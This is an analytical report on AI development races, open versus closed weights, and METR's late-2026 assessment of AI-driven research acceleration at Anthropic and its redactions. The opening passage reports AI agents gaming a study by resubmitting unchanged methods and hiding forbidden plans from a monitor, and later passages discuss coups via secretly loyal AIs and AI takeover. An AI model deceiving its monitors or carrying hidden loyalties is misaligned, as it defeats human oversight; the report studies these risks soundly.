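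The agents also cheated occasionally. The study's monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from a flagged attempt. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that was might have escaped the monitor.

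Chen and colleagues expect safety research to become slower as the problems get harder. A fault that appears only after an AI has worked for several days can't be studied in 30-minute experiments. Feedback is easier to get in capability research, so that work may speed up more. In a version of the earlier example, again with invented numbers, the safety delay (S) starts at 12 months and the lead (L) at 18. AI then makes the rival's research three times as fast, which cuts L to six months. AI also does some share of the safety work ten times as fast as people did.

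| Share of safety work that AI speeds up | S (months) | L (months) | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 3.9 | 6 | The careful developer, by 2.1 months |
| Half | 6.6 | 6 | The careless developer, by 0.6 months |
| A quarter | 9.3 | 6 | The careless developer, by 3.3 months |

Speeding up the AI further would hardly help in the second row. Even if it did its half of the safety work instantly, the other half would take six months, which is the entire lead.

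## Open weights and closed laboratories, 2023 to 2026

Publication shortens a careful developer's lead only if its rivals can use what they read. The 2015 argument assumed they could, though in Sutskever's version rivals would also need a huge amount of hardware. Since 2023 the leading laboratories have published less about their methods, while other companies have released the weights of models almost as good as theirs. These changes provide some evidence about how much hardware matters.

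### What a downloader gets

A paper explains a method, but a reader who wants the model still has to write the software, collect the data, work out any details the paper left out, and pay for the training. Code saves the programming and some of the guesswork, but the reader still has to train the model. Weights are the trained model itself. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, the file can run to several hundred gigabytes, and a company that has it can adapt the model to a specialised task within hours on one high-end chip.

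The weights reveal much less about how to build a better model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Someone who downloads one of these models can run and retrain it but can't repeat the work that produced it.

Most people can't run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

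### The hardware needed to build a successor

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the calculations used to train three models. The times are illustrative and were calculated for this report. They assume that each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in training. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 has 64 chips, and the cluster that xAI said it used for Grok 4 in 2025 has 200,000. The largest clusters have grown since then.

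| Model | Weights | Calculations in training | Time on 64 chips | Time on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7 years | 20 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 82 years | 10 days |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 620 years | 10 weeks |

Somebody with enough hardware to run a leading open model has nowhere near enough to train the next one. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion. The times also leave out the experiments a developer runs before the final training.

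However, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to GPT-5's 150, with an estimated computing total about one-eleventh as large. Epoch AI also reported in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year earlier or even more recently.

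The protection hardware gives therefore depends on what makes an AI dangerous. If an AI is dangerous because it is ahead of all others, only the owners of the largest clusters are a concern. If any AI above some fixed level can do catastrophic harm, the cost of hardware only delays when many people can build one.

### DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, along with the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the best closed models, so OpenAI's secrecy gained it at most about four months. Rivals already knew from o1 itself that the approach worked, and that may have been the most useful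 hint.

A commenter on *It Is Untenable*, a 2025 LessWrong post about the neglect of open models in AI scenarios, says that other groups reproduced reasoning within a few months of DeepSeek's publication, sometimes for less than $5,000. The commenter's example is DeepScaleR, a tiny model that could compete with leading ones at school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, though it was hopeless at nearly everything else. The cost was low because DeepScaleR's developers started from a small model that DeepSeek had released, so they did not have to pay to train one from scratch.

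The same commenter worries that one good paper might someday show how to turn an ordinary open model into a weak AGI. This is Bostrom's case of the missing last idea, and R1 makes it easier to imagine. But R1 didn't put small developers ahead. Mozilla's estimate of the gap between closed and open models fell almost to zero after R1's release, then widened to 3.3 percentage points as closed reasoning models improved, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open models of summer 2026 for it. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can score well on a benchmark without being useful.

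### Closed methods, open weights

In March 2023, OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 without details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to be so open in its early years. By 2025, Google DeepMind reportedly had a six-month embargo on some papers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this secrecy would make open models fall much further behind, because the laboratories making nearly all the algorithmic progress at the frontier had stopped publishing. That hasn't happened so far. Chinese developers kept publishing, staff changed jobs, and companies learned to train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. Selling access to a model gives rivals some of the means to imitate it, even if the laboratory publishes nothing.

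In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta let almost anyone download the weights of later versions. In April 2026 it released a stronger model, Muse Spark, without its weights. In August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

OpenAI had already released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 and gpt-oss-120b scored 141, about the same as a small closed model OpenAI had launched six months earlier. A company gives up little of its lead by releasing a model like this. The large American laboratories now mostly withhold their research and sometimes release an open model that is no longer their best.

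### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, signed an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and four days before the letter there had been reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed within days. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, listed in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic had not signed.

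The letter argues that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without paying to train their own, and keep a few suppliers from controlling everyone else's work. It acknowledges that nobody can control weights after their release, but says that defenders need AI as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company would. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

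Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access and competition, but saw no reason to assume that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In his main example, biology, a capable model might help somebody make a pandemic virus quickly from easily bought materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and firmer action against selling advanced chips to China and against large-scale distillation.

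Almost everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody can download, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. OpenAI's immediate interests explain its signature less well, though the letter didn't oblige it to release anything.

### Defence, scrutiny and recall

The best recent evidence that open models help defenders comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted to use AI to analyse the attack logs, but commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so it ran open models on its own computers. OpenAI's closed models carried out the attack, which supports the letter's point that keeping weights private doesn't make a system safe. But Hugging Face could have analysed the logs without publicly available weights if, before the attack,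 a scheme had given vetted defenders less restricted access to closed models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists other benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, and the supplier can't change or withdraw a model they depend on. Some safety research also requires the weights, since a researcher can't study a model's internal workings through a chat window. Access to the weights helps with the kind of outside criticism that Bostrom thought safety work needed, though outsiders still can't check everything without the training data.

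The drawback of open weights is that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how people use the model or take it back. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can correct it for every customer at once, but after an open release people can keep using the old copies.

Timing also favours attackers in some cases. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The makers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes before users receive them, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital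 can't, as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both may be right about different targets, since a browser company can automate its defences far more easily than a hospital can.

### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and find out when a closed model first reached it.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
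|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks only | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, but the choice of test can greatly change the result. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, only 71 days behind closed models at release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a test of programming for unusual machine-learning problems and finds that the same model had only just matched GPT-4, which was then more than a year old. Tests with unpublished questions have tended to show larger gaps than public tests.

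The lag also varies. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because closed models had stayed ahead of it and no better open model had appeared. The best American open model was 177 days behind. These figures count from the day a closed model went on sale. A laboratory may have been using the model internally for months before that, so its real lead over people who depend on open weights is longer.

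AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in cyberattack ability had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025. It warned that this did not mean open models would soon repeat the large jumps that the closed Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3, an open model released in August, nearly did. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That is a lag of about four months on one benchmark. Anthropic has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but Epoch AI's separate estimate of 6–7 months for the same model isn't very different.

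### What a few months are worth

The value of such a lead depends on the speed of takeoff. In the earlier growth model, two developers have the same hardware, and the first doubling of their software takes 30 days. A follower that starts four months later does badly in every case except the slowest. When the leader completes its fifth doubling, its software is 2.4 times as advanced as the follower's if r is 0.7, and 16 times if r is 1. If r is 3, the leader finishes five doublings in 73 days, before the follower has begun.

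Daniel Kokotajlo drew the same conclusion when readers asked why *AI 2027* hardly mentions open models. He replied in the comments on *It Is Untenable* that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance", and agreed that this depends on takeoff speed. The post's author asked how an AI that terrifies everyone in 2027 could be harmless in 2028, when anybody could download an equally capable one. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent AIs would by then be watching for terrorists and would know how to contain an attack, though he said he wasn't confident of this. Such a defense also depends on somebody controlling those superintelligent AIs, which is the problem the careful developer was trying to solve.

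Open weights therefore matter least to the outcome of a race in a hard takeoff, the case the 2015 argument was about, as long as the leader keeps going. They matter much more if the leader pauses. Suppose the careful developers build an AI that can do AI research by itself, see that it is unsafe, and pause for a year to fix it. If the lag is four months and other companies keep releasing their weights, a government or company with a large cluster can download an equally capable AI and start using it eight months before the safety work is finished. That government or company would be more like the rival in Sutskever's email than like Dr. Amoral with an internet connection. The open developers might slow down without new closed models to distil, which would lengthen the lag by an unknown amount.

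### Alexander's revision

Scott Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten. He was now neutral. He thought open weights probably couldn't last, but preferred to let this become clear rather than campaign for a ban.

In a footnote he explains that he and other early critics of OpenAI "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet" and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. If so, anyone with an open model could have been their own frontier laboratory. In fact, he writes, people can use an open model but can't improve it.

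The training figures support most of this, but "can't improve" is too strong. Retraining a model for a particular purpose is cheap, although making one that beats the leading models is expensive. The revision applies better to his version of the argument than to Sutskever's or Bostrom's, which had already allowed for scarce hardware. Because of the hardware barrier, the argument no longer applies to hobbyists, but it still applies to the owners of large clusters.

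Alexander also argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so open developers aren't undermining control that the large companies already have. If the companies did learn to control AI, he thinks their lead of about six months would give their AIs time to warn people and prepare defences, and the defenders would keep an advantage afterwards. He says this lead has held for several years and will probably continue.

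Six months is about right for cyberattacks and somewhat too long for general ability. More importantly, the full six months are available for preparation only if the closed AI is already safe when it reaches the dangerous level. If making it safe takes four months, two remain, and if it takes a year, the uncontrolled open version arrives before the closed one is safe. Preparation also often takes longer than invention. A software company can find and repair its worst flaws in six months, but a vaccine programme, Amodei's example, would barely have started.

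Alexander expects criminals to misuse open models for hacking, some companies to lose billions of dollars, and governments then to panic and ban open weights long before the damage becomes intolerable. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack on the list he consulted killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should prompt a ban before a huge one is possible. He argues that campaigning for a ban in advance would use up goodwill that AI safety groups need to address the risk of an AI takeover, which may come without warning.

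This is sensible advice for a small movement with limited influence. But Alexander admits attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that the small attack might never come. Suppose terrorists attempt a biological attack at random once every two years on average, and AI takes six months to go from doubling the harm to multiplying it by a thousand. There is then a 78% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, in those six months. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent. If they came four times as often, the chance of no warning would still be 37%.

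A ban after the first attack would also do nothing about weights people had already downloaded. It could stop the release of more dangerous successors, which is enough if models improve in small steps and the ban comes quickly. But if the model used in the first attack could already do much worse, punishing the company that released it would not remove the copies.

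## Measured acceleration and withheld evidence, autumn 2026

Governments can respond to a warning only if somebody outside the AI companies sees it. The companies hold the best evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is starting, including the test scores of unreleased models and records of how their staff use AI. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to some of these records. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

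### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what its staff saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. The staff also interviewed about 15 employees, though not on the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

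To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on its other evidence as well, METR judged that progress had been roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

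Much of this depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's own estimate, published in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate had not otherwise changed.

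METR acknowledged weaknesses in the index. It covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at everything else. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a point near the top of the scale need not represent the same gain in ability as one lower down.

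The doubled rate fits a single step up in late 2025 followed by steady progress at the new speed, which would not be an intelligence explosion. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of a similar earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that sped up progress without AI doing the research. But reasoning models first appeared well within METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone can't explain why progress sped up again a year later.

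### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez wrote in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

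The 80% is a share of the increase in speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without AI would be 1.18 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

Other measures of AI's help give very different numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports how much more code the company's engineers produce, and *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outsider's estimate of how much faster research engineering had become by early 2026. Anthropic's staff also estimated their own productivity in informal polls.

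| What is measured | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model | 12 times |
| Code shipped per quarter by the average Anthropic engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's progress on its index, from all causes | 1.9 times |
| The part of that progress due to AI, calculated from METR's figures | 1.6 times |

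METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Even if the 12 is accurate, it can be consistent with the 1.6. If AI makes two-fifths of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1.6 times as fast. If AI did that two-fifths instantly, the whole job would still go only 1.7 times as fast.

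By this reasoning, better AI will speed up Anthropic much further only if it takes over more kinds of work. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people at present, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It also found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

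### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information. Because they did, METR writes, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

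Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the decision, argued that a roadmap for going faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about, ETV Bharat reports. This applies the 2015 argument for secrecy to evidence about danger. Anthropic, in the role of Dr. Good, is withholding part of the evidence that the race has sped up, because Dr. Amoral could use it to speed up too.

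The argument has some force. Suppose a rival is still progressing at the old rate and the missing pages would let it match Anthropic's current rate. In one year, Anthropic makes as much progress as used to take 1.9 years, while the rival makes only one year's worth, so secrecy lets the gap widen by almost a year of progress at the old rate. But the nearest rivals also use their own models for research and have probably found many of the same methods. The pages might help a developer further behind more, if it had the computing power to use them.

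The redactions leave the public unable to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic let METR publish the speed but removed most of the reasons for attributing it to AI, along with the analysis of what might slow it down. The acceleration may fade if it came from one large discovery, but it may compound if it came from AI doing a growing share of the research. METR's own team disagreed about some of this after seeing the evidence, and readers of the public version cannot tell who was right.

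The redactions also do little to ease the competitive pressure. In the 2013 race model, learning about a rival's capability can by itself raise the risk, and readers of the public version still learn that Anthropic had doubled its speed.

Anthropic was also preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast, but they would be less pleased to see its methods given to competitors. A company that cared only about its share price might have made the same cuts, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

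Some useful evidence could be published without helping rivals much. METR could publish each team member's estimate of the speed-up and of AI's share in it, which would show how much they disagreed. A second group could examine the same records and reach its own conclusions without seeing METR's. Neither step would satisfy a reader who distrusts all evaluators with access, but two independent judgements are much better than one. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

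### Anthropic's warning threshold

The measurement matters to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for crossing it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by that point to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

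Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

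In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed survey of staff. Anthropic's reports can therefore be right that the danger is low and still give weak reasons for thinking so.

A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

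Part of this dispute is about which baseline to use. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times the earlier rate, nearly the doubling in Cotra's first condition. But it is only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI, well short of the doubling Anthropic discussed in August. A company that can choose its baseline after seeing its data can delay its own safeguards for months without saying anything false.

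### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks the reaction to METR's findings confused two kinds of recursion. He calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make better iron, or railways carried the rails for new railways. Strong recursion means that a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which he believes has never happened.

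Ball accepts METR's assessment as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. He suspects that human researchers, following goals set by human managers, usually specify the "well-specified tasks". He thinks letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because every leading company also relies on AI for safety work such as monitoring agents and finding security flaws.

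The distinction is useful for deciding whether people are still in control, but less useful for judging speed. People could keep choosing the goals while AI cut the work from years to months, and a rival would still be left behind. The boundary is also unclear. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If that share keeps rising, researchers will at some point be approving work they have no time to check. Ball would presumably not count this as human control, since he wants people in charge "not just in name but in actual fact", but it will be hard to say when that point was reached.

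Ball mentions two other sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were also speaking for themselves. They objected, among other things, that what METR could publish lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Ball adds that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that companies have also enormously increased the computing power they use to run models, including those that write code and design experiments.

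Earlier in the year, Todd had described in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* how AI companies' revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models and then more revenue. The leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Spending of this kind fits METR's explanation, because a company that pays to run thousands of AI researchers is using AI to do research. But the fastest takeoffs in Forethought's growth model come from software that improves itself on a fixed amount of hardware. If Anthropic instead needs several times as much hardware every year just to keep up its present speed, its progress will slow when the money or the chips run short.

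### Shorter forecasts and calls for a pause

Many forecasters took METR's findings as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, made the largest public revision. Eli Lifland, as quoted by Zvi, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues now put the chance of an AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind about a 4% chance, and Lifland calculated that the acceleration put the world five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

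Paul Christiano, who had made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, said that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. His gradual takeoff also ended in an intelligence explosion, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. METR seems to have found the visibly faster research that he expected before the explosion.

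Mowshowitz was alarmed too, but less sure about the date. He put the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned against any plan that depends on superintelligence arriving, or not arriving, that year. He was puzzled that so many people were surprised, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months.

These forecasts should not count as additional evidence beyond METR's assessment. Lifland and his colleagues name that assessment as the largest single influence on their revision, so an error in it would carry over into their forecasts.

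They also depend on whether the acceleration compounds, as a calculation with illustrative assumptions shows. If Anthropic continues at a steady 1.9 times its old rate, progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate will take five years and three months. If the speed instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is roughly what happened in the past year, the same progress will take about 18 months.

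| Months from now | Speed if progress stays steady | Speed if it compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

After six months, the compounding case reaches 2.8, still at the edge of METR's confidence interval for the current value. With data this noisy, an evaluator might not be able to tell the two cases apart until six of the 18 months had passed. The evidence Anthropic withheld is about the cause and could settle the question sooner.

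### A lead that nobody can see

A company that keeps its best models and methods to itself could also gain a decisive advantage before anyone outside knows. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that companies may use their most capable systems internally long before the public sees them, above all to speed up AI research. Safety checks done only before a public release would miss this internal use, as would a regulator who judged progress by the products on sale.

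Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how someone might use such a lead. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a coup, but AIs doing their work might not refuse. The head of a company or a government might order AIs to obey them alone, or build in a secret loyalty that the AIs pass on to the successors they design. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

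Comparing developers' leads with safety delays leaves out the danger that the winner rules badly, because it counts any victory by the careful developer as a success. A developer can be extremely careful about losing control of its AI and still be a bad ruler, and a developer that is careful today may have different leaders in a year. Chan and colleagues see a danger even before anyone wins, since the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict between countries.

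The danger comes from a company's work going unseen and unchecked. A few well-placed outsiders can watch the company without giving its methods to every rival, so publishing everything isn't the only protection.

### What Chan and colleagues ask of governments

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has an unusual group of authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI who have since warned about its dangers, and Pachocki and Clark from the competing companies. The group argues that only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

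They ask governments to start by requiring companies to accept on-site auditors and to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in important research decisions.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments prepare ways to slow an explosion down, such as a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues, and the option of shutting down dangerous experiments. Some AI research would have to run on computers disconnected from outside networks. Countries would need to develop ways to verify an agreement on pace before they needed the agreement. The last group of proposals is meant to help society cope. It includes emergency plans for cyberattacks and for losing control of an AI, and ways for citizens and every branch of government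 to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

None of this requires a company to publish its methods, which may help explain how people from rival laboratories could sign it. The weak point is the government, because the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat notes, and a government that obtained such powers might be tempted to use them for itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

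Some of this has begun voluntarily. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the acceleration assessment, which began earlier on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August risk report under a third set of terms, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

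| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, published October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact anything, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, published November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not public, and removed most of the best evidence |
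| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No prior approval; limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model design |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review and didn't use it, probably because METR had seen so little. A company has more to withhold when an evaluator learns more. The embedded team's terms look like the best of the three, since METR can publish without permission and the permitted redactions sound much narrower than the ones Anthropic made in November. But Anthropic could interpret "details of model design" very broadly, and its interpretation won't be clear until the team tries to publish something the company would rather withhold.

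Embedded evaluators can't stop anything themselves. They also depend on the company for access, and Anthropic could end a voluntary arrangement when it mattered most. A legal requirement would help protect that access. It would also cover companies that never volunteered, and the argument about careless developers applies most to them.

### Reporting in confidence

A government could review evidence that is withheld from the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then ask their own experts about the 80% figure and the limits on further progress, and Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing unless somebody leaked the information.

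Such a report could leak, and a foreign government would have good reason to try to steal it. If a company reports only to the head of government, two small groups share the secret instead of one, and either might abuse it. A legislature is slower and leaks more, but some of its members belong to the opposition and have good reason to object. Regular reports on a few agreed measures would probably be safer than one enormous document, since readers could be warned by a figure such as the share of research done by AI without learning much about how to copy the work.

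### Agreeing on a pace

In September 2026, while METR's staff were working inside his company, Dario Amodei urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", KSL reported. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

METR's finding made the appeal look awkward. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic, listed actions by Anthropic that were hard to reconcile with the appeal, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because a company that wants everybody to slow down together may feel that it has to keep up until the others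 agree.

If all developers agreed to hold to the old rate of progress and kept the agreement, a careful developer would gain time for safety without losing any of its lead. A developer working at 1.9 times the old rate makes a year's worth of progress in a little over six months, so holding to the old rate would leave each one more than five months of every year to check what it had built. But a developer that secretly continued at 1.9 times the old rate would gain almost a year's worth of progress on the others every year, so each would want proof that the rest were keeping to the limit.

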